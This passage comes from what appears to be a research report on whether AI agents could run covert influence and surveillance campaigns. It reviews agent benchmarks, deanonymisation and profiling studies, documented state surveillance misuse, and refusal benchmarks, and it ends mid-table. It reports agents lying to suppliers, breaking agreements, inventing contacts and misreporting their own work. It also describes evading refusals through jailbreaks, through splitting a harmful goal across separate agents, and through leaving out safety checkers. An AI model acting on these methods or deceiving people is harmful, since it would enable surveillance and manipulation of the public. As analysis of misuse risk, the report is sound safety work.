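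In a campaign, by contrast, most steps can fail without stopping the others. An agent that botches one post in a hundred will make about two bad posts in 200, which probably won't matter. But if one botched post in ten reveals that an agent runs the account, for instance by including part of its instructions, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 200 posts will expose it. An operator can therefore tolerate many ordinary mistakes but very few that expose the account.

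Losing accounts works in a similar way. If an operator has 40 accounts and each has an independent 5% chance of removal every week, about 29 remain after six weeks, and the chance of losing all 40 is practically zero. But the accounts may share a signature, such as a posting rhythm or a favourite phrase. If investigators have a 5% chance of spotting that signature each week and removing every account, the average number left after six weeks is still 29, but the operator has a 26% chance of losing them all at once. Matching timing, for example, linked four prolific Moltbook accounts.

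Using one agent for every persona makes shared failures more likely. The same model writes all the posts, perhaps from the same notes, so one recurring error or wrong note can affect all 40 accounts. Any estimate of the campaign's chance of success that treats the accounts as independent is therefore too high. The 13% figure is too low, because a campaign can survive most mistakes.

### A year in a simulated business

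Vending-Bench, a test from the AI safety company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending machine business. In the current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the simulation lasts a year and the score is the average over five runs. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. Without help, it looks for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and deliveries arrive late.

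*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens of output. The model can see only 69,000 tokens at a time, about a thousandth of what it writes over the year, so it depends heavily on its notes and reminders. In this respect, the test resembles a campaign more closely than METR's test does.

In the original version, which Andon Labs published in early 2025, every model had runs that broke down. Agents forgot orders, or wrongly assumed that goods had arrived and reordered them, and some got stuck in loops they rarely escaped. One agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decided that its business had closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. The breakdowns did not coincide with the model's record filling up, so a longer memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

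Newer models keep operating for the full simulated year. In a competitive version from the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It also broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

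That is decent evidence that a current model can pursue a goal through thousands of steps while deceiving the parties it deals with. But the setting is easier than an influence campaign, mainly because the agent can check its bank balance every simulated day and see at once whether a price change was a mistake. An agent trying to change a town's trust in its mayor would have no such number to check. The year is also simulated, so the agent doesn't have to cope with real websites that change their login pages partway through.

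Running a real shop proved harder. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude agent run a small store in Anthropic's office. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the first phase lost money because mistakes and exploitable discounts compounded. For a while, the agent told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Business improved in the second phase, but the organisers had introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and extra agent roles at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model.

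### AI Village

AI Village's setting is the closest to that of a campaign. Sage, a non-profit, has run it since April 2025. Several agents, built on different companies' models, each have a computer and an email account and share a group chat. Sage gives them an open-ended goal, lets them work for a few hours a day and makes everything public.

The agents' first goal was to pick a charity and raise as much money as possible for it. In about a month they raised roughly $2,000, using a fundraising page and a Twitter account. Viewers could send them advice during that period, so the agents were not working entirely alone. Next, Sage asked them to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. In June 2025, 23 people came to a reading in a San Francisco park, which a human volunteer ran on site. While organising it, the agents spent time on a mailing list of 93 contacts that one of them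 had made up and the others treated as real.

Later that year, agents running on Claude models wrote about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up claims, and most never reached anyone because the agents had also invented the addresses. On Christmas Day, an agent whose goal was to do random acts of kindness sent an unsolicited thank-you email to the programmer Rob Pike, who responded furiously in public. Sage then told the agents to stop emailing strangers.

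For someone running an influence operation, agents' false beliefs about their own work are a much bigger problem than their false claims to strangers, which the operator may be spreading on purpose. If an agent reports that it contacted 300 journalists when only a few dozen emails arrived, the operator will plan the next week around the wrong number. Drift would hurt too, especially in a group, where one agent's odd idea can become everybody's project. Repetition might be the most dangerous of the usual failures for a covert campaign, because it annoys readers and gives investigators a pattern to look for.

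These agents ran on models from 2025, and the time horizons METR measures have since grown several times over. The episodes show which mistakes to look for, but not how often a model from late 2026 would make them.

### Does success on software tasks carry over?

There are decent reasons to think that these gains extend beyond programming. Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use, none of which is specific to programming. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with single steps, so progress on long chains should help in other domains. METR has since found similar exponential growth in other domains, although the horizons started from very different levels. Most of the tasks in a campaign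 are also far shorter than a working week.

METR's tasks are limited to those with answers that a program can check. Developers can train a model on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, and the model can often test its own work before submitting it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mostly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that scores were substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it.

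METR tested this gap directly in its November update. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, the best recent designs, from models such as Claude Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier the best designs were clearly below it.

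Results from ordinary work support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how agents perform on tasks inside the company. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and handled 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

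Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives real-world horizons of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google at an 80% success rate. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times longer. These ratios call for some caution because they compare actual work with an extrapolation, not with METR's own measurements. Employees may also give agents vague tasks, or ones that nobody could have finished. But campaigns consist of vague tasks, and an instruction such as "Make people in this town doubt the mayor" is vaguer than almost any an OpenAI researcher would give.

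So the software results are good evidence for one part of the second premise and weak evidence for the other. An agent built on a current model can very likely read threads, write replies and keep notes for weeks, because each of those jobs is short and a failed one usually does little harm. It is much less certain that the agent can tell after ten days that nobody outside its own accounts is reading, work out why and change course, because models still do worst when they must use judgment without a reliable score.

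However, an operator may not need the agent to do that part, because a person who checks its notes against the live accounts each morning could catch an invented mailing list or a repeated slogan.

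## Gathering and processing information about people and events

Agents are better suited to gathering information than to most other work in a campaign. An operator who wants to sway a town has to learn what its residents argue about and whom they listen to, and for someone who only wants to watch a group of people, information may be enough. Both jobs break down into thousands of short tasks, such as reading one post and filling in one record. Current models can very likely keep this up for weeks, but it is less clear how often their records are accurate.

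### From posts to records

Suppose a bus company wants to know what its passengers complain about. A scraper, a program that copies web pages in bulk, collects posts that mention the company. A model translates any in foreign languages and extracts the route, time and complaint from each post. The software then links accounts that seem to belong to the same passenger, so that a commuter with three accounts isn't counted as three people. The model scores each complaint for urgency and drafts a one-page summary for Monday's meeting.

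A bus company could use a language model to turn riders' posts into records of service problems. From a post that reads, "Forty minutes in the rain outside the hospital again, and my shift starts at seven," the model can fill in the stop, the time of day and the problem, with a confidence rating for each. It can also infer that the writer probably works at the hospital. The bus company doesn't need that information, but someone compiling files on hospital staff could collect it by adding one field to the record.

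| Step | Who did it before | What a language model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Scrapers | An agent can decide what to look for next |
| Translate | Translation software, with linguists for slang and dialect | Dialect, and live conversation |
| Extract | Analysts, who read the posts | A structured record of every post |
| Link identities | Skilled investigators, for important targets | A search for each account, at a few dollars |
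| Score | Analysts, or crude keyword counts | A judgment with a confidence rating |
| Report | Analysts | A draft in the office's own template |

Analysts were therefore the bottleneck from extraction onwards. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) argues that the cost of this labour has protected many people more than secrecy has. The researchers tested models on social media posts from two fictional protest movements. A typical case was 37,000 words long, which would take a person about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to link the accounts and classify the people behind them. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, linked accounts about as well as the best closed models on the easy and medium cases but fell behind on the hard ones.

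### Finding facts on the open web

The best-known test of web research is BrowseComp, which OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* describes as 1,266 questions that no single search can answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. Teams of agents do better. R&D World (2026), citing Anthropic's figures, lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% alone and 93.3% with several agents.

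Current agents can usually find an obscure fact if it is public and has one right answer. Questions about private individuals are often harder because the answer may not be online or several people may share the name. The BrowseComp benchmark gives agents no credit for recognizing these problems and stopping. It also doesn't test whether they can cope with people who expect to be watched and plant false details. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of agents that research public sources, concludes that researchers have shown these agents working under favourable conditions but have not validated them in real use. Even the most complete system in the review had only been tested on the assumption that its tools returned genuine information.

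Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, tested a profiling agent on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. The agent started with each person's name and employer, kept a list of the facts it found, and used each new fact to choose the next search. Running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found about 96 facts per person, of which 93% were correct. Human experts found about 15 per person, all correct.

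The agent took 21 minutes per person and the experts took 18, so its advantages were depth and price (under $3 a person) rather than speed. A GPT-4o version took about five minutes and found 70 facts. But at 93% accuracy, a profile of 96 facts contains about seven false ones, none of them marked. The subjects were also academics, who leave unusually tidy public records and whom Chen and colleagues chose as a worst case for privacy. However, these models are now more than a year old.

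### Putting names to accounts

Most people who post under a pseudonym rely on nobody taking the trouble to identify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent could identify people from their posts, and at what cost. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarized each user's comments, removed names and links, and asked an agent with web search to identify the person. The agent identified 226 users correctly (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no name in most of the remaining cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or between $1.50 and $6 per correct identification.

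For larger tests, they divided the work into four steps.

1. A model extracts clues from a person's posts, such as job, city and interests.
2. The software converts the clues into a list of numbers and finds the candidates whose lists are most similar.
3. A model compares the closest candidates in detail and picks one or none.
4. The software gives a name only if the confidence score is high enough.

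Given 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, this method matched 45% of the profiles to the right account when set so that 99% of its answers were correct. Without the detailed comparison, it matched only 4.4%. An older statistical method, which compared attributes such as employers and programming languages, matched 0.1%. A language model can work from ordinary comments. Researchers had been linking anonymous records to people for decades, but *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) points out that this took expertise and software built for each task.

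Linking a person's posts to each other is much easier when they post a lot. Lermen and colleagues also split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match each user across them. At 90% precision (nine out of ten matches correct), they matched 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) used newer models. They generated 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum, removed direct identifiers, and asked agents to name each interviewee. The five best set-ups succeeded 47% to 48% of the time, and two of them used open-weight models. Without web search, three open-weight models could still name 15% to 28% of the interviewees from what they had learned in training. Blocking an agent's access to search would therefore not fully protect people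 who are already well documented online.

These rates probably overstate the danger to an average user, because the people in both studies had made their identities public somewhere. Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches (3.4%) among 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names. Nobody knows how many more matches were possible, because those interviews have no answer key.

Wrong answers are a separate danger. When the right name appeared in an agent's search results but the agent settled on somebody else, it named a specific, uninvolved person in 82% of cases. An operator can filter out many such mistakes because the better models' stated confidence is a fairly good guide to whether they are right. For the six strongest set-ups with search, keeping only the names that the agent marked as high-confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%.

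Agents can also estimate where people are. In Anthropic's tests, the best models used one week of a person's tweets to locate the person's home with a median error of about 20 km. At least one of six models placed 135 of the 1,697 users within a kilometre, usually because the user had mentioned a dormitory, a street or a similar landmark. With photographs, Claude Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km. Top players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from Street View images, average around 151 km on a similar task.

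### Personalised phishing

Phishing messages trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. Spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient, which used to require a person to research each target. Spear phishing is therefore a useful test of whether automated profiles are good enough to act on.

Early experiments suggested that language models could automate spear-phishing. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) recounts one in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote personalised messages for 600 members of the British Parliament. In another, with 9,000 people at a large university, model-written emails that appeared to be internal worked as well as emails by communications professionals. Lermen and colleagues cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues that also automated the research on targets. Agents built comprehensive profiles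 of 88% of the targets, and people clicked on the resulting emails about as often as on those written by human experts.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker on how people actually behave. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) rated emails that a model wrote from public social media data as natural, relevant and not very suspicious. Rating an email in a study is different from opening one in a busy inbox, and a click alone often does not compromise a computer.

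### Documented surveillance operations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance operations that the company found among its users between January and July 2026, each labeled with a GTG ("Generative Threat Group") number. Anthropic picked its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such use is, and the company can only see what users did with Claude.

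| Operation | What Claude did | What people did | What Claude refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese religious-affairs desk (GTG-14020) | Translated and summarized sources; drafted dossiers and daily digests | Chose targets; supplied sources and templates | Anthropic reports no refusals |
| Recruitment aimed at Uyghurs in Syria (GTG-14010) | Turned group chats into profiles; drafted approaches; translated replies | Extracted the chats with other software; offered people money to inform | Covert interrogation and large-scale creation of fake personas |
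| Chinese "stability maintenance" units (GTG-14021) | Compiled daily reports; flagged people for "control" and sorted them into categories | Supplied report templates and a list of outlets to search; tried again after a refusal | A weekly report, though further prompting produced similar guidance |
| Iranian security units (GTG-34007) | Analyzed 155,216 tweets; wrote surveillance software | Supplied the tweets; defined what counted as opposition | Explicit profiling and propaganda, but not many of the software requests |
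| Commercial profiling platform (GTG-54009) | Classified posts; wrote posts for invented personas | Designed the categories; supplied the posts | Anthropic reports no refusals |

The religious-affairs desk is the clearest example of a model replacing analysts. According to Anthropic, the unit once had many teams, and a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month. One operator ran four lines of work at once. The targets ranged from Catholic cardinals and the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan to private citizens, and each dossier had a place for leverage that officials could use against the person. Anthropic does not say how many of the dossiers were accurate, and a template can make a thin dossier look as complete as a good one.

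In the Syrian case, the operator spoke no Arabic but used Claude to keep up a recruitment effort in Syrian dialect over several days. The information came from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude helped to profile people who might be vulnerable because of money trouble, separation from family or disillusionment, and the operator singled out those with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Claude also played an Arabic-speaking consultant who checked the messages for mistakes. Anthropic describes recruitment attempts but does not report that anyone agreed.

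The label GTG-14021 covers three separate users engaged in "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest and dissent. A city's cyber police unit had Claude query a government database and prepare daily reports. A user linked to a police academy obtained guidance that named 10 private citizens for "control", which could mean intercepting a petitioner, issuing a coercive summons or monitoring someone closely. A state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad and wrote a manual so that colleagues could do the same. It also asked for the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

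The Iranian unit used its 155,216 tweets to select 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. At ten seconds a tweet, one person would have needed about 11 working weeks to read them all. The organisation behind the unit claimed to have watched and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, though Anthropic doesn't attribute that total to Claude. A second Iranian unit used Claude mainly for programming and built, among other things, a browser extension that was disguised as a prayer-times tool and harvested people's identities from social networks.

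The commercial platform was still a pilot when Anthropic found it in June. Anthropic links it to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The platform's operator gave Claude about 25 posts at a time, and Claude returned each writer's location, political leaning and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with confidence ratings. The operator had also prepared more than 255 fake accounts. Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages of the system against real targets.

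People decided which groups to watch, but Claude often helped to pick out individuals. It flagged possible targets for "control" in China, scored possible recruits in Syria by how approachable they seemed, and did the analysis that led the Iranian unit to its 39 accounts. People would still have decided whether to summon or arrest anyone. This kind of surveillance needs little autonomy, because an official can keep it going indefinitely by starting the same job every morning. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says AI is making surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target.

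Influence campaigns use the same methods. GTG-84006, an Iranian exile-opposition operation, profiled people inside Iran to tailor its messages. Some operators need a closed model only to build their systems. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system runs on local models, so banning the account did not shut it down.

### When most of the people flagged are the wrong ones

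Suppose an agency wants to find 100 protest organisers among 200,000 accounts. Its classifier correctly labels 95% of organisers and 95% of everyone else. It flags 95 of the organisers, but also 5% of the other 199,900 accounts, or 9,995. Fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts belong to organisers, although the vendor can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy.

The share of flagged people who are real targets is

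$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

where π is the share of real targets in the whole group, *s* is the chance of flagging a real target and *f* is the chance of flagging anyone else. Here π is only 0.0005, so *f* matters far more than *s*. For even half of the list to be right, the classifier would have to clear more than 99.95% of ordinary accounts.

Lermen and colleagues use a similar formula for identity linking. They estimate that their method could identify about 9% of the people who have a match, at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 has one. That estimate is fragile because they tested only about 5,000 accounts without a match, and a single false identification among them would have lowered the estimated precision below 5%. They found none, but the true false-identification rate could still be 6 in 10,000, which would produce about 67 wrong names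 for every right one.

The agency may accept a list like this, because it narrows 200,000 accounts to about 10,000 and misses only five organisers. Having an agent investigate everyone on the list would cost $10,000 to $40,000 at the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid. A second check as accurate as the first would leave about 90 organisers and 500 others if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. They probably would not be, since a model that misreads a sarcastic post once is likely to misread it again. But an office that has to produce a certain number of reports can use false ones too, and an agency that wants to frighten people can also do so by summoning the wrong person.

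Operators have more reason to care about mistakes that could expose them. A recruiter who approaches the wrong person may lose the whole operation, whereas an influence campaign that wrongly classes someone as persuadable usually just shows that person a post that doesn't interest them.

When a security service wrongly flags someone, the error can be serious for that person and hard to correct. The Iranian units' case-management system kept files that listed a person's national ID number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and included a tab marked "action". Someone who had quoted a protest slogan to mock it could have such a file and never find out which post led to it.

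## Willingness to help: tests of refusal

Claude refused some of the surveillance operators' requests, although one operator got similar guidance by asking again. Someone running an influence campaign would also face refusals, and the third premise is that they can avoid them. Researchers measure refusal with misuse benchmarks, which are fixed sets of harmful tasks given to many models under the same conditions.

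### How a misuse benchmark works

A misuse benchmark for agents consists of harmful tasks, tools for carrying them out and a grader. One task in *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is to find a seller of forged passports and order one by email. The agent gets imitation tools for searching, opening web pages and sending email, so no email leaves the test computer. The search returns two invented sites, and the agent has to notice that the first gives no contact details and try the second.

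The grader is mostly ordinary code. It checks whether the agent called the tools in the right order and wrote to the right address, and it gives partial credit if only some checks pass. A language model judges only whether the email asks for the passport described. A separate judge looks for refusals in everything the agent wrote, because agents sometimes run a search or two before declining.

Each harmful task also has a harmless counterpart. The counterpart to forging a passport is finding the official consular website and reporting a lost passport by email. An agent that can't do this probably failed the harmful task because it lacked the ability, so its failure isn't evidence of good safeguards.

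### Refusal and completion

An agent's score on harmful tasks depends on two quantities. If *r* is the share of tasks it refuses and *c* is the share it completes among those it accepts, then the share of all tasks it completes is

$$H = (1-r)\,c$$

Suppose two models take the same test.

| | Refuses | Completes, of the tasks it accepts | Score | Score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 80% | 8% | 80% |
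| Model B | 10% | 30% | 27% | 30% |

Model B looks more than three times as dangerous, and it is more useful to an operator who can't get past refusals. But if someone finds a way around model A's refusals, it completes 80% of the tasks, while model B never gets above 30%, assuming that the tasks a model refuses are no harder than the ones it accepts. A low score can therefore come from good safeguards or from poor ability, but only poor ability still protects people once the safeguards fail. Some researchers remove refusals altogether to measure ability alone.

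In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a real example of model A. It refused 85.2% of AgentHarm's tasks and scored 13.5%. Andriushchenko and colleagues then wrapped each request in a jailbreak they had written for chatbots and barely changed. A jailbreak is text designed to stop a model from refusing. Refusals fell to 16.7% and the score rose to 68.7%. On the tasks it no longer refused, Claude scored 81.9%, almost the same as on the harmless versions of the tasks, so the jailbreak had not made it less capable. Without a jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the tasks and scored 82.2%.

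Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the 2024 scores don't describe current ones. The benchmark, which is still in use, has 110 basic tasks, ten in each of 11 categories, and variants bring the total to 440. Disinformation is one category; others include fraud, harassment and terrorism. Some of the simulated tools imitate social media functions, such as searching for users of X. Overall scores average all 11 categories, and refusal rates differed between categories, so a model's overall score is only a rough guide to how it would treat a request for disinformation.

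### Newer models do not always refuse more

The AI company xAI has published AgentHarm results for three of its models, all without jailbreaks. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives answer rates of 8% and 10% for the model's two modes. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives 14% with reasoning and 4% without. By April 2026, the rate had risen to 30%, according to the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

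Grok 4.20 answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's chat test. Those requests differed from AgentHarm's tasks, so the gap between the two results doesn't come entirely from the tools. Still, the gap is consistent with what Andriushchenko and colleagues suspected in 2024: training a model to refuse in conversation only partly carries over to its work as an agent.

The system prompt, the standing instructions that a framework gives the model, also affects refusals. xAI got fewer harmful answers from Grok 4 Fast by adding safety instructions there. In xAI's automated audit of Grok 4.20, the model cooperated with misuse in 18% of agent scenarios, and in 32% when the system prompt encouraged misuse. In OpenClaw, the operator writes the system prompt and would have no reason to include the safety instructions that kept a published score low.

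*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer, mostly small models on 101 pairs of AgentHarm tasks. It measured how often an agent took at least one forbidden action and how often it finished the job. GPT-5.4-nano took a forbidden action in 51.5% of the harmful tasks but finished only 13.9%. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 8.4% and 6.9%.

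The first count matters more for an influence campaign. If an agent is told to publish ten false stories and stops after three, it has failed the task, but those three are still online.

### Posting on a forum

*SAFEARENA* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that click through websites in a browser, as people on a social network do, whereas AgentHarm's agents call tools by name. The agents use working copies of four kinds of site: a Reddit-style forum, a shop, a code-sharing site and a shop's management system. The researchers wrote 250 harmful tasks and 250 similar safe ones. Misinformation is one of the five categories of harm, and they added forums about politics and Covid-19 where agents could post it.

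GPT-4o completed 34.7% of the harmful tasks, and Qwen-2-VL, an open-weight model, completed 27.3%. (These percentages match 52 and 41 of the 150 harmful tasks that people wrote by hand, but neither gives a whole number of tasks out of 250.) These models are long out of date too.

SafeArena's grading is more useful today than its scores. It sorts each run into one of four levels: the agent refuses at once, starts and then refuses, tries and fails, or succeeds. GPT-4o reached one of the last two levels in 68.7% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 36.0%. About half of GPT-4o's attempts failed, so an equally willing but more capable model would have completed roughly twice as many harmful tasks.

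Tur and colleagues also calculate a safety score that accounts for ability. They take only the safe tasks an agent completed and calculate the share whose harmful twins it did not complete. An agent that completes 100 safe tasks and 40 of their harmful twins scores 60%. A less capable agent therefore gets no credit for not completing harmful tasks it probably couldn't have done.

The misinformation tasks can be very simple, though. In one example, the user supplies a racist falsehood presented as a scientific finding, and the agent only has to post it as a reply, which a script could do. The task tests whether a model will post an obviously vile comment on a forum. Most influence operations would avoid such comments because they want their personas to seem like reasonable people.

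### Harm split into ordinary steps

Most requests in an influence campaign would look much like the fishing museum's. The agent might summarize what people in a town complain about, write a friendly reply to a retired teacher or suggest a good time to post. Each task is harmless alone, and a model that refused them would be useless to honest customers. They become harmful only because one operator is using them to run forty fake personas posing as local residents.

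Early evidence suggested that models were bad at noticing when a harmful task had been split into innocent-looking steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out all the tasks it had previously refused when Tur and colleagues gave it one step at a time.

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on this idea, with 2,653 tasks that average about 12 steps each. In a typical task, the agent has to repair or finish some software. The files contain a gap, and the agent can only fill it and make the program work by doing something harmful, such as leaking private data. The researchers ran the tasks on three frameworks, OpenClaw, Claude Code and IFlow, mostly with open-weight models. Another model read the full record of each run and decided whether harm had occurred.

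The attacks succeeded 73.63% of the time with Qwen3-Coder in Claude Code. The researchers had used this pairing, among others, to filter out unworkable tasks, which may have raised its score. Even so, GLM-4.6 in Claude Code scored higher, at 82.90%.

The framework strongly affected how often models did harm, but neither framework was consistently worse. Kimi-K2 did harm in 71.1% of tasks in OpenClaw and 24.6% in Claude Code, while its successor, Kimi-K2.5, did harm in 50.0% in OpenClaw and 78.3% in Claude Code. Of the six models that ran in both, three did more harm in OpenClaw and three did more in Claude Code. A refusal rate measured in one framework may therefore be badly wrong for another.

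AgentHazard is weaker evidence about influence campaigns than its size suggests. All ten of its risk categories concern computer security, and none covers disinformation. It doesn't score refusal separately, so Qwen2.5-72B's low rates of 20% to 24% could mean that the model recognized the trap or that it couldn't finish the work. AgentHazard also tested no models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

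*LPS-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did test those companies' models, on 570 cases with imitation tools. Some cases involve a malicious user, and one type splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking parts. An agent passes only if it detects the harmful goal and stops before doing any harm.

| Model | Passed when the user split up a harmful goal | Passed on all types of malicious request |
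|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.9% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.2% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 | 25.0% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.5% | 9.0% |

Models can quickly learn to recognize a harmful purpose behind ordinary steps. The pass rate on split-up goals tripled from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and doubled from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These models have newer successors, so the exact rates don't describe the latest models. The grader seems reliable. Two people checked 216 of the runs without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with each other on 210, and the grader matched them on 202 of those.

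Social media is one of the benchmark's seven areas. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed 77.9% of those cases, GPT-5.1 75.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 14.3%. These figures include cases in which an honest user gives vague instructions and the agent should have asked for clarification, so they are not refusal rates. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did much worse with vague honest users than with malicious ones.

In every LPS-Bench case, the same agent can see every part of the harmful goal. A careful operator could divide the parts among separate agents, so that the agent answering the retired teacher has no record of the other 39 personas. Training would not enable that agent to detect a purpose that appears nowhere in its instructions, notes or messages.

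### Useful instructions can weaken refusals

The formula for the score treats refusal and ability as separate quantities, but improving one can change the other. Zhang and colleagues gave their five models skills (reusable instruction files) drawn from successful work on harmless tasks. Across AgentHarm, LPS-Bench and a test with household objects, the skills raised success on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points on average. They also raised the share of harmful tasks in which the models took a forbidden action by 10.3 points.

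The researchers compared runs of the same harmful request with and without skills. Of the 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them, while only 11 of the 165 unsafe runs became safe. Skills that matched the task had a larger effect than skills picked at random, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the change. A clear list of steps plausibly leads the model to continue to the next step when it might otherwise have stopped to consider the request.

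An operator might therefore weaken a model's refusals unintentionally by installing a good set of instructions for running a social media account. Zhang and colleagues could undo most of the damage by adding a checker that examined every tool call before it ran. For one model, this cut the share of harmful tasks with a forbidden action by 24 to 46 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. But the checker is part of the framework, so anyone running a covert campaign on an open-source framework can leave it out.

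### Short tasks and imitation tools

All of these tests are much shorter than a campaign. An AgentHarm task requires between two and eight tools, and an AgentHazard task takes about a dozen steps. A long campaign gives the model more chances to refuse, because the notes it rereads each morning accumulate evidence of what the accounts are for.

Suppose an agent runs six times a day for six weeks, and in each session it has a 2% chance of working out the purpose from its notes and refusing. Over 252 sessions, it is almost certain to refuse at least once. But in most frameworks the next session starts with a fresh context, so the operator would lose about five sessions and might not even notice. The result would be different if the agent wrote its objection into its memory file, where every later session would find it. A benchmark of short, separate tasks can't show which of these would happen.

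Imitation tools are easier to use than real ones, as Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge, so they probably inflate completion rates. But a model might recognize an imitation as a test and refuse more often than it would in real use. Grok 4.20's output mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 9% of xAI's audit runs, and the model may have detected this in other runs without mentioning it. The two errors push the final score in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Researchers can't ethically find out by having agents post disinformation to real voters.

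### InfoOps Bench: who will write the propaganda?

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant test of willingness, uses real propaganda. It draws on a system that collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. Software extracts specific claims and removes duplicates. A language model then rates how much harm each claim would do if it were false and many people believed it, and another model checks the claim against mainstream news and fact-checking sites. The benchmark keeps the high-harm claims, except those found to be true, and adds 50 new ones every week so developers can't train a model on the answers in advance.

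The researchers gave each claim to 17 models in four ways, ranging from a bare request for a social media post to a prompt that told the model to act as a news influencer or an advocacy campaigner. None of the prompts mentioned disinformation or the claim's source.

A judge model then sorted the responses. A post could amplify the claim by adding invented details or sources, preserve it, or attenuate it by removing most of what made it harmful. A model's integrity score is the share of responses that neither amplified nor preserved the claim. The table gives the results from July 2026, along with those of two control tests.

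| Model | Integrity | Amplified the claim | Wrote posts on harmless political facts | Wrote posts critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 1.1% | 70% | 55% |
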